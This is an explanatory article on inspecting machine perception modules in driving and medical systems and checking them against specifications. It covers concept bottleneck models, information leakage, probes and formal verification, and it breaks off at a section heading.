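# Inspecting a machine perception module and checking it against a specification of correct perception

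## What a perception module does and what checking it involves

A perception module is the part of an automated system that turns sensor data into a description of the world. In a self-driving car the data come from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and the description is mostly a list of nearby road users. In a hospital the data may be a CT scan and the description an outline of a suspected tumour. Other components, called downstream modules, act on the description, such as a planner that chooses the car's path or a controller that works the brakes. They often have no other information about the surroundings, so the planner may not avoid a cyclist that the list omits.

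People check a perception module by comparing its output with a specification, the designer's statement of which outputs are correct or acceptable for which inputs. This comparison is difficult because the output may be inside a network in a form that nobody can read, and because for many everyday objects nobody has managed to write a complete specification.

### One frame, from pixels to braking

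A camera at the front of a car might produce an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about six million numbers. An object detector, usually a neural network trained on example images, maps those numbers to a short list. Each entry has a box (four numbers that define a rectangle in the image), a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A frame is the sensor reading at one moment together with the output the software computes from it.

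Suppose the list for this frame contains a parked van with confidence 0.97 and a pedestrian, half hidden behind the van, with confidence 0.62. The network learned to produce these scores, and a score of 0.62 does not guarantee that 62 percent of such detections are right. Engineers usually set a threshold, and the software discards any entry that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.7, it would discard the pedestrian from the list.

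Many systems also compute a segmentation map, which assigns every pixel one class, such as road, pavement, vehicle or person. The map follows outlines more closely than a rectangle does, and it covers things that are not separate objects, such as the road surface.

A planner needs positions in metres, so other software combines the boxes with lidar and radar data to place each object on the ground. A tracker then links the new detection to detections of the same object in earlier frames, producing a record called a track, which gives the object an identity and a speed. If the pedestrian was 4.00 metres from the car's lane one frame ago and is 3.86 metres from it now, at ten frames a second, she is walking towards the lane at about 1.4 metres per second. Real trackers smooth over several frames, because one noisy box would otherwise produce an absurd speed. At 1.4 metres per second, she enters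 the lane in a little under three seconds. A car 30 metres away and moving at 10 metres per second arrives in three seconds, so the planner brakes. All the information it used about the pedestrian came from the perception output.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the errors in such a list into state, existence and classification errors. A state error is a wrong value for a real object, such as too low a speed. An existence error is a real road user missing from the list or a listed one that does not exist. A classification error is a wrong label for a real object, such as "cyclist" for a pedestrian.

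A perception error that lasts only a few frames can cause a collision. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated run of Apollo, an open-source driving system, in which the software detected a pedestrian and planned a path that accounted for the pedestrian. It then lost the detection for a few frames and planned a new path as if the road were clear. When it detected the pedestrian again, the car could no longer avoid the collision. In another run, the car stopped for an obstacle that did not exist.

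A wrong class can do similar damage even when the object stays on the list. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that radar detected her roughly six seconds before the impact, and that for the next five seconds the software alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". Whenever it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car. Streetsblog USA (2019) quotes the NTSB's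 finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

### The task, the component and the four steps of a check

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) uses separate notation for the correct output and the software's output. A perception task is a function T: X → Y that takes each input in a set X to the correct output in a set Y. A component that performs the task is another function, C: X → Y, which its builders intend to approximate T. For object detection with a camera, X is the set of camera images and Y is the set of possible collections of boxes. YOLO, a widely used detector, is one C for this T, and a rival detector is another. A frame is a pair (x, y), and it is a misperception if y ≠ T(x).

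Read literally, that condition is very strict. If a box is one pixel too wide, y differs from T(x), so a real detector presumably misperceives in most of its frames. Salay and colleagues therefore separate benign misperceptions from hazardous ones. Missing a vehicle close to the car may cause a crash, while missing the same vehicle far away may have no effect. Nobody has a formula or program for T, even though the notation may suggest otherwise. Engineers have T(x) only for a finite number of images, those for which somebody has recorded a correct answer, or reference label.

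With T and C in hand, a check has four steps.

1. Expose the output: obtain C(x) in a form that a person or a program can read. This is easy when the module emits boxes, and hard when one network runs all the way from pixels to steering commands.
2. State what is correct: write down T, or as much of it as anyone can.
3. Compare the two over many inputs.
4. Decide what a mismatch means. The module may be wrong, but so may the reference label, and the specification may be stricter than the vehicle needs.

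Step 2 combines two separate jobs, which Hoss and colleagues, following earlier work, call concept specification and performance specification. The concept specification lists the properties the module should report, such as a pedestrian's position, size and motion. The performance specification states from what distance, how soon and with what confidence the module should report them.

For step 3, Hoss and colleagues use a testing scheme that adds the choice of test scenarios, which is easy to forget. The comparison covers only the inputs someone chose to record, so a module can agree with its specification on all of them and still fail in conditions they don't include, such as snow.

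Seshia (2021) gives an example for step 4 in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*. He and his collaborators studied an automatic braking system that used a neural network for vision and found several images that the network misclassified. One error was of no concern for the braking system and another was a real hazard, but an accuracy score counts them equally.

### Why testing the behaviour is not enough

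One could object that the purpose of the car is to drive safely, so testers should check the driving instead of the perception output. Seshia's advice partly supports this. He asks "How do you specify 'a car'?" and recommends starting from a requirement on the whole system, for example that the distance between the vehicle and any object always stays above some minimum. That requirement is easy to understand and involves no pixels or boxes.

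A car can pass a test even if its perception module fails. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that a car may avoid a pedestrian because its detector works, or because a planner with a random element happened to choose a path that missed the pedestrian. It may also have reacted to something unrelated. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes a car that leaves good clearance around an obstacle it never detected, and that might hit the obstacle on the next run, or 2,000 runs later. Even 100 repetitions may not reveal the problem. If a car hits the obstacle on one run in 2,000, and the runs are independent, it has about a 95 percent chance of passing 100 runs in a row.

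Harder tests do not solve the problem either. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), passing a critical test does not generally mean that an automated driving system will pass less critical ones, though most test methods assume it does.

Some requirements concern perception directly, and no record of the car's movements can show whether it met them. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) gives the example of a traffic rule that requires drivers to check the blind spot before changing lanes. If the blind spot happens to be empty, a car that changes lanes without checking follows the same path at the same speed as a car that checked.

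Crash counts can also miss failures. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about two dozen occasions on which Waymo's robotaxis failed to slow or stop properly for its buses. None involved a collision, so a count of crashes would have missed them all. A count of traffic violations would have revealed the problem but not its cause.

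Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January in which a Waymo car stopped and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether a school bus with active signals was present. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Retraining the detector would not correct the assistant's error, although to a bystander the incident would look much like a detector missing the flashing lights. Waymo had already announced a software recall in December 2025. According to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), federal regulators were investigating in November 2026 whether the recall had worked.

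Koopman and Wagner (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, want designers to build in observability points, where a tester can read the system's intermediate results, so that vehicles "pass the right tests for the right reason". The perception output is an obvious candidate because it shows at what range the car detected an obstacle and whether it had the class and size right. Checking this output cannot replace tests of the whole vehicle, since a bad planner can cause a crash even when the perception output is perfect.

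### The rule nobody can write

In ordinary software, one person writes a specification, another writes a program, and a tester compares the two. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, assumes this order. Vision doesn't fit it, because nobody can write the rule that leads from pixels to "pedestrian". Engineers use machine learning for that reason, but checking the result still requires some statement of that rule. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that learning is used because clear requirements are lacking, yet verification needs them.

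In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) calculated what share of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 remains usable when either a specification or a human-readable implementation is missing. They gave more weight to the strongly recommended methods. With a readable implementation but no specification, about half of each group remains usable (0.50 for verification, 0.52 for testing). With a specification but an unreadable implementation, the share is 0.97 for testing but only 0.26 for verification. The calculation leaves out the case where both are missing, which best fits a camera network.

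Koopman and Wagner observed in their 2016 slides, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, that training data already act as "de facto requirements". Salay and Czarnecki do not accept training data as a substitute for a specification. A specification covers a possibly infinite set of cases, whereas a training set is finite and may underrepresent the rare, dangerous ones. The labels can also be disputable. The essay *Computer vision is badly defined* gives examples of images that are hard to label, such as one that shows only part of a bus, one that shows only a wheel of a type that delivery trucks share, and a drawing of a bus.

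Some perception tasks are harder to specify than others. Salay and Czarnecki consider "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precise enough for conventional programming with lidar or radar. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" is not precise enough, because no complete list of conditions defines a pedestrian. A specification can still include partial conditions. For example, anything upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is very probably a pedestrian, though this condition misses a person in a wheelchair. Anything eight feet tall or more is very probably not a pedestrian. These two conditions leave many cases undecided.

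And even the partial conditions run into what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. A logical specification needs a vocabulary. In slightly shortened form, their condition for a pedestrian in an image I reads:

∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I: Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(…), with l ≠ l′ and a ≠ a′

The formula means that the image contains two different legs, a torso, two different arms and a head, all connected in the right way. The logic is fine, but an image is an array of brightness values and contains no legs for the variable l to refer to. To evaluate Leg(l), the checker needs a rule for identifying legs from pixels, and nobody can write that rule either. A trained leg detector could take the place of the rule, but the check would then only compare one learned component with another.

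Salay and Czarnecki suggest changing the language, for example to a jointed wire-frame model of the body, which a person can understand and a program can fit to pixels. Researchers have used models of this kind, called deformable part models, to detect pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki concede that such a model still learns partly from examples. This shortens the regress, but it is not obvious that anything could end it. Practical methods mostly take their vocabulary from people who label images or from a detector that has already labeled the objects.

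### Faithfulness

The comparison also assumes that the checker, the person who compares outputs with the specification, sees what the system actually uses. Faithfulness is the degree to which this is true. Correctness instead concerns how well the description matches the world, or T(x) in the notation above. When the planner's only input is an object list and the checker reads that same list, faithfulness is nearly automatic. It becomes doubtful when a separate process produces the description for the checker.

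The Uber crash involved a failure of correctness alone. A log entry with the class "bicycle" would have been faithful, because the software used that class to predict the woman's path. But the class was wrong, and a checker could have found the error by comparing the log with the video.

Salay and Czarnecki distinguish introspective explanations, which describe a model's actual reasoning, from justifications, which are learned descriptions of how a human might defend the same answer. Suppose a network labels a woman "pedestrian" because of the crosswalk stripes under her feet, and a separate text generator adds that the figure is upright and has a head and two legs. The description is accurate, but the network used none of those features, so it may miss her on a road without stripes. Comparing the generated text with the specification would not expose this fault, because the two agree. Salay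 and Czarnecki conclude that only introspective explanations can support a safety argument.

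## Building systems that output a readable description of the scene

How a designer connects the readable description to the rest of the system affects its faithfulness. In a modular pipeline, the perception module passes only the description to the next component. An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into a decision, though it may have an extra branch that outputs boxes or maps for people to view. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed set of named properties, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone.

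In the table, x is the sensor input, c is the readable description, and y is the answer or action. An arrow means the system computes one quantity from the other.

| Design | Computation | Effect on y of editing c |
|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | x → c → y | y can change |
| End-to-end network with a side output | c ← x → y | none |
| Concept bottleneck model | x → c → y | y can change |
| Concept bottleneck with a side channel | x → c → y and x → y | y can change, but c is only part of the input |

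If editing the description cannot change the answer, a checker cannot use the description to learn what the answer depended on. The description may still show what information the network could extract.

Relying on a readable description has drawbacks. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) describes the modular pipeline as the conventional design in the car industry. The pipeline's main advantage is that engineers can trace a malfunction to one module. But it relies on features that people chose, such as lane markings and vehicles, it is expensive to maintain, and its hand-written planning rules can make a car overly cautious. An end-to-end network needs less of this manual work, but without intermediate outputs engineers struggle to find where an error began.

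### A two-stage system for retinal scans

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that is still a good example of the modular design, because its developers also measured how the readable stage affected performance. The AI company DeepMind built it with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light, and recommends one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

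The first network turns the scan into a tissue map, which gives every point one of 15 labels for anatomy, signs of disease or image artefacts. The second network receives only this map and outputs the referral, along with probabilities for several diseases. A clinician can open the same map in a viewer.

The team trained the two stages on different data. For the first, people outlined tissues by hand in 877 scans. They marked only about three of the 128 slices in each, which took roughly as much work as outlining 21 complete scans. For the second, the team collected 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, ran the first network on all of them, and paired the resulting maps with clinical labels.

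De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 other patients. They determined the correct referral for each patient from records that included what doctors had learned later. The system chose the wrong referral for 5.5 percent of them. Eight experts (four retina specialists and four optometrists) judged the same scans, and the best two had error rates of 6.7 and 6.8 percent. The other six did significantly worse than the system. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of them came close to the system's error rate. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

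The team also trained a one-stage network to predict referrals directly from scans. Its error rate was the same, 5.5 percent, so using the readable map did not measurably reduce accuracy on this task.

When the team tried a scanner from another manufacturer, the error rate rose to 46.6 percent on 116 patients. The tissue maps showed that the first network was causing the errors by labelling unfamiliar textures as extra layers of the retina. The system runs five separately trained copies of this network, and their maps now differed strongly, which was a second warning. The team added 152 hand-marked scans from the new device, retrained the first network and left the second unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4 percent, or 4 of the 116 patients. With so few patients, the difference from 5.5 percent is not significant.

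A checker can therefore tell whether an error came from misreading the tissue or misjudging the disease, which the referral alone would not reveal. But the second network is as hard to interpret as any other, and a correct map does not explain why the network made a particular referral. The map can also omit something a diagnosis needs, since it allows only one label per point. De Fauw and colleagues warn that the design may not transfer to diseases for which such a map is insufficient.

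### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to build the readable stage into almost any neural network. They resize one layer so that it has exactly one unit per concept, and they train each unit to match its concept. The prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x)), with g: ℝᵈ → ℝᵏ and f: ℝᵏ → ℝ

Here g maps the d numbers of the input to k concept scores, and f maps the scores to the answer. Every training example needs a reference label for each concept as well as for the answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts:

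- Independent training fits f to the true concept values and, separately, fits g to predict those values from the input.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

In the joint formula, L_Y penalises wrong answers, L_C penalises wrong concepts, and λ weights the second penalty. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network, and the names attached to its middle layer lose their meaning.

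In one experiment, the models predicted arthritis grades from 0 to 3 on knee X-rays labeled with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The joint model had a root mean square error of 0.418, slightly better than the standard network's 0.441. The other experiment used photographs of 200 bird species labeled with 112 attributes. The joint model misclassified 19.9 percent of the birds and the standard network 17.5 percent. A network that predicted the attributes only as a side output had the lowest error, 16.2 percent, but editing its attributes could not change its species prediction.

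Editing the predicted concepts in a bottleneck model can change its answers. Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values, as a radiologist might do on noticing that a supposed bone spur is an artefact. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped the independent and sequential bird models, though it took several groups of attributes to gain much. The joint bird model did not improve, and in a joint knee model with a very small λ, supplying the true concepts made the answers slightly worse.

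A bottleneck can also reduce reliance on irrelevant cues. In another test, each species appeared against one kind of background during training and a different kind during testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7 percent of the birds. The joint bottleneck did better but still misclassified 48.2 percent.

The bird attributes are imperfect reference labels because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. A crow whose wings are out of view is still labelled as having black wings. A network could therefore score well by recognising the species first and then producing the matching attributes, which reverses the order in the diagram x → c → y.

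### Leakage: scores that carry more than their names

Some corrections give poor results because the scores in the middle layer are usually decimals between 0 and 1, which can hold more information than a yes or a no. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true concepts cannot separate them. Suppose that g outputs 0.93 for fur and 0.91 for tail when the image shows a cat, and the reverse for a dog. Then f can classify the animal by which score is larger. A checker who reads "fur: yes, tail: yes" would find both concepts correct for every image but would not learn how the model distinguishes the animals.

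Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms of it using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. In these definitions, Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's score for that concept, and Y is the correct answer.

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The score reveals more about the answer than the true concept does.
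- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The score reveals more about another concept than the true concept does.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and carried no information. Decimal scores for the concepts still separated odd digits from even ones more accurately than yes/no values did.

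On the bird data, a model can often name the right species while getting some attributes wrong. A joint model that Havasi and colleagues trained with λ = 0.01 named the right species in 82.1 percent of the photographs but got all the attributes right in only 0.1 percent. The second measure is strict, because one wrong attribute out of 112 counts as a failure, and Koh's joint model with the same λ got about 97 percent of individual attributes right. Even so, with λ = 0.1 all the attributes were right in 47.9 percent of the photographs, while the species accuracy was nearly the same. When Havasi and colleagues supplied the true attributes, the sequential and joint models got worse, because the corrections erased the extra information carried in the decimals of the predicted values.

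Leakage is hard to notice because it does not lower the accuracy of the answers. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test for it. The test ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, takes the weakest ones, and trains two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true values and one from the model's scores. If the second classifier does much better, the scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

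However, a low leakage score does not prove faithfulness. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both forms of leakage for four designs, each trained once. The original bottleneck scored 0.052 for task leakage, and a design called ECBM scored lowest, at 0.002. But ECBM predicts its answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores had little to leak.

### Remedies, and how far they work

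The simplest remedy is to pass only yes or no to f, and to train f on true concept values. In the bird experiment of Havasi and colleagues, this "hard" bottleneck got all the attributes right in 68.0 percent of the photographs and the species right in 79.5 percent. Part of its remaining disadvantage came from predicting each concept separately, which allowed it to assign both fur and scales to one animal. Havasi and colleagues therefore had the network predict the concepts in sequence, using the earlier predictions for each new one. This raised the figures to 81.4 percent for attributes and 81.7 percent for species, and corrections by hand now improved the answers. Training took 200 passes through the bird data instead of 150.

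Yes/no values limit the hidden channel but don't eliminate it. Eight of them have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 species its own code. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even random, meaningless yes/no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple images. Training f separately on true values helps more, because f never learns to use such a code, so including one in g's output wouldn't improve f's predictions. Almudévar, Hernández Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a score sufficient if it keeps all the information about its concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Ordinary training rewards only sufficiency, so their method also rewards minimality.

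None of this helps if the list of concepts is too short. A model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if nobody included "scales". Havasi and colleagues handle this with a side channel, a set of extra unnamed values that the network learns by itself, and they measure how complete the named concepts are:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

A score of 1 means that the readable concepts contain all the information in the image about the answer, and a lower score means that they contain only some of it. The unnamed values may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

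Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, which makes a model without leakage inaccurate. On this view, leakage is benign as long as the model stays accurate and improves when people correct its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain an answer if concepts are missing. But a leaky model is harder to inspect, because it may be right for reasons that nobody can read. A strict bottleneck with missing concepts makes more mistakes, but its answer depends only on values that the checker can read.

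Espinosa Zarlenga tries to keep leakage benign by training the model to answer well when all its concepts have been corrected. In practice, nobody would correct all of them. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, examined what happens when only some are corrected. They trained bird models with a side channel on 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training, the fully corrected models did slightly better than the uncorrected ones. But in 91.2 percent of the sequences, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

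Verghese and colleagues suggest that f learns to rely on particular combinations of concept scores and side-channel values. Correcting one concept leaves the side channel unchanged, which creates a combination that did not occur in f's training. They added a penalty for each individual correction that increases the error, and the share of harmful sequences fell to 51.4 percent. The largest increase in error within a sequence also fell, on average from 0.0054 to 0.0004 in units of the training loss, while species accuracy stayed at about 78 percent. The remaining harm is small on average, but correcting a few concepts still does not guarantee a better answer.

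### Side outputs in driving

End-to-end driving networks mostly use side outputs. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn list the common kinds: segmentation maps, depth estimates, predicted movements of other road users, and cost maps, which show how the network rates each possible path. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning* (2023), a review, describes a planner from Uber's research group that reads lidar data and a map, and outputs both boxes for other road users and a cost for each path. The car takes the cheapest path. Training minimises

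L = L_perception + β L_planning

where β sets the weight of planning. Both branches start from the same internal features, the vectors that the network computes from its sensor data. But the formula only asks for good boxes and good paths. Nothing in it requires the path to depend on the boxes.

Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of human drivers. In most recordings where a pedestrian steps into the road, the car in front also brakes. The box branch learns to find pedestrians, but the planning branch may learn to slow down when it detects brake lights. On ordinary roads, a checker would see a correct box followed by correct braking thousands of times. If there were no car in front, the box would still be correct, but the car driven by the network might not brake.

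*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) expresses the difference using S for the perception state and Y for the plan. P(Y | S) describes which plans accompany a given perception state in recorded driving, while P(Y | do(S)) describes which plans would follow if someone set that state by hand and changed nothing else. The two can differ because weather, road layout and traffic affect both S and Y. Comparing boxes with recorded driving provides evidence only about P(Y | S), however long the recording is.

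To test whether the plan depends on a detected pedestrian, the tester has to remove the pedestrian from the features that enter the planning branch, keep the rest of the scene, and see whether the car still brakes. Erasing the pedestrian from the camera image is not enough, because the plan and the readable description are both computed from the image and could change for separate reasons. Deleting the pedestrian's box from a pure side output cannot change the plan, because the planner does not read that output. Removing the pedestrian from the features is easiest when the planner receives a separate vector for each road user. If it receives a single block of shared features, the tester must first use probes to find where the network represents the pedestrian.

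*CausalVAD* (2026) reports a rougher version of this test. It adds noise to the features a planner uses to account for other road users, and separately to those for the map. In VAD-tiny, a small end-to-end planner, the strongest noise on the road-user features increased the average path error from 0.74 to 0.98 metres and the collision rate from 0.44 to 1.87 percent. The same noise on the map features increased the path error to 2.35 metres. The plan therefore depends on both, and seems to depend more on the map. For the modified planner that *CausalVAD* proposes, noise on the road-user features increased the path error only from 0.54 to 0.63 metres. This planner could be more robust to perception errors, or its plans could depend less on other road users. Adding noise cannot distinguish between these explanations, but deleting a single pedestrian might.

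Some planners seem to need their side outputs very little. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) compares training with and without them for TransFuser, a planner whose side outputs are a top-down segmentation map and a list of detected road users. Its planning score was 83.6 with them and 82.6 without. The one-point difference may come from better shared features, so it does not show that the plan uses the detections.

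Designers can also train the plan to agree with the readable output. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) gives the planner features for individual objects and uses the network's own predictions of lanes and other vehicles' movements as training signals for the planned path. A plan that runs through a detected car counts as an error during training. This training favors using the detections, but the planner could still do well by using other cues that correlate with them, so the deletion test remains necessary.

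## Reading perceptual content out of a network's internal features

A planner's features are typically a few hundred unnamed numbers. A tester who wants to delete a pedestrian from them can find where the pedestrian is represented by using a probe, a small model trained to predict one named property, such as "pedestrian present", from the features. A concept bottleneck model must be trained with its concepts from the start, but a tester can add a probe to a finished network without changing it.

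### Training and testing a probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the simplest kind. Suppose one layer of a network turns an image into a vector h of 512 numbers. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a list of 512 weights, b is a single number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The tester needs images with a reference label for the property. They run each image through the network, store h, and adjust w and b until p matches the labels. Then they measure the probe's accuracy on images that they held back. With driving data, these should come from separate drives, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, held out whole driving logs for this reason when they trained probes to read a car's speed and acceleration.

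A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probes for language models. If 85 percent of the images contain no pedestrian, a probe that always answers "no" scores 85 percent. It also helps to run the same probe on a network with random weights, since even random features carry a surprising amount of readable information. Belinkov also describes a control that replaces the labels with random ones. A probe that still scores well must have memorised its examples. The gap between its scores on the real and random labels, called selectivity, shows how much of the accuracy is due to the features. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity. The control suits properties of single words, and it isn't clear how to apply it to photographs.

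Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some favour the most powerful one available because it gives the best estimate of the information in h. But the pixels already contain everything the camera recorded about the pedestrian, and a large enough probe would be a second detector. A linear probe shows whether the network has already arranged the information so that it can be read with one weighted sum, which is a narrower and more useful test. The 2016 paper found that reading it this way gets steadily easier in deeper layers. If a linear probe fails, the information may be missing, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

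### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads, because the probe has no effect on the network's answer. Suppose the last layer of a planner computes a braking score y = a·h from features h, and a probe finds pedestrians along the direction w. Adding αw to the features changes the braking score by α(a·w), which is zero if a and w are perpendicular. The probe could then detect every pedestrian even though the part of the features it reads has no effect on braking.

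In practice, networks' features do seem to contain information that the networks don't use. Belinkov and two colleagues trained language networks on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the networks' features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that features can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer reads. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined models that answer questions about images and listed "unused hidden cues" among the causes of wrong answers.

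To check for this, the tester can run a deletion test, in which the simplest edit removes the part of h that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

The tester then runs the remaining layers on h′ and compares the result with the original output. If the braking score doesn't change, the planner did not rely on that direction, though it may still get information about the pedestrian from another one. If the score does change, the cause could be something else partly aligned with w, such as crosswalk stripes. The score may also change simply because the edited features are unlike those of any real image. Repeating the test with changes of the same size in random directions provides a useful comparison.

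### Body parts inside a pedestrian detector

Sometimes a checker wants to find information that a network encodes but does not use. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, attached linear probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to two trained object detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, neither of which outputs body parts. Each probe marks where its body part appears in the image. If a probe finds an arm where the detector reports no person, the detector may have missed a pedestrian.

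The probes were rough. Schwalbe and colleagues measured the overlap between each probe's map and the reference label, where 1 is a perfect match. With tuned thresholds, the overlap ranged from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes in Mask R-CNN, and from 0.14 to 0.34 in EfficientDet. The resulting alarm was still better than guessing. Given one image in which the detector had missed a sizeable part of a person and one in which it had not, the alarm ranked the faulty image higher about 70 percent of the time for EfficientDet and 63 percent for Mask R-CNN. At a strict setting for EfficientDet, at least 95 percent of the flagged images were faulty, but the alarm found only about a tenth of all the faulty images.

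When the team inspected the most suspicious images, they found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. The list of boxes alone would not have revealed this weakness. A probe error can also trigger an alarm, so a person still has to look at the image.

### "The road strongly bends to the right"

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used a probe to state a safety requirement. They studied an Audi network that turns a camera image directly into the car's next waypoint and heading. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. The steering condition is a simple inequality on the output, but nobody can define a right-hand bend in terms of pixels. They therefore used human-labelled examples to train the probe, a small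 network called the input property characterizer, to recognise such a bend from neurons close to the output.

The proof then has to cover only the last few layers. Let h be the values of the neurons that the characterizer reads, r(h) its answer, and F(h) the steering that the remaining layers compute. A solver searches a set S of possible neuron values for a counterexample:

h ∈ S, with r(h) = 1 and F(h) = "far left"

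If S contains no neuron values that count as a right-hand bend and also produce far-left steering, then no image whose neuron values lie in S can do both. The solver can skip the early layers, which makes the problem small enough to solve.

The result depends on S. If S contains every possible vector, the solver finds counterexamples that no camera would produce. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. These limits were often still too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. The proof covers only values within the recorded limits, so a monitor in the car has to give a warning when values fall outside them.

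Under these conditions, the team proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead, and they suspect the main reason is the network itself.

The proof also assumes that the characterizer recognises every right-hand bend. Cheng and colleagues relax this assumption by introducing γ, the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses it. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ. This probability can be misleading because γ is a share of all images, not just those with bends. If 2 percent of images show right-hand bends and the characterizer misses half of them, γ is 1 percent and the guarantee holds with 99 percent probability, although the proof covers only half of the bends. The opposite mistake, reporting a bend on a straight road, only makes the proof harder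 to obtain.

The method failed at the start for some properties. Characterizers for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a network with a small output discards information irrelevant to that output, so its last layers may contain nothing about those vehicles. If so, the suggested waypoint cannot depend on them, which a checker would want to know. But the characterizers may also have failed because they were too weak or had too little data.

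### Con-spec: specifications in words

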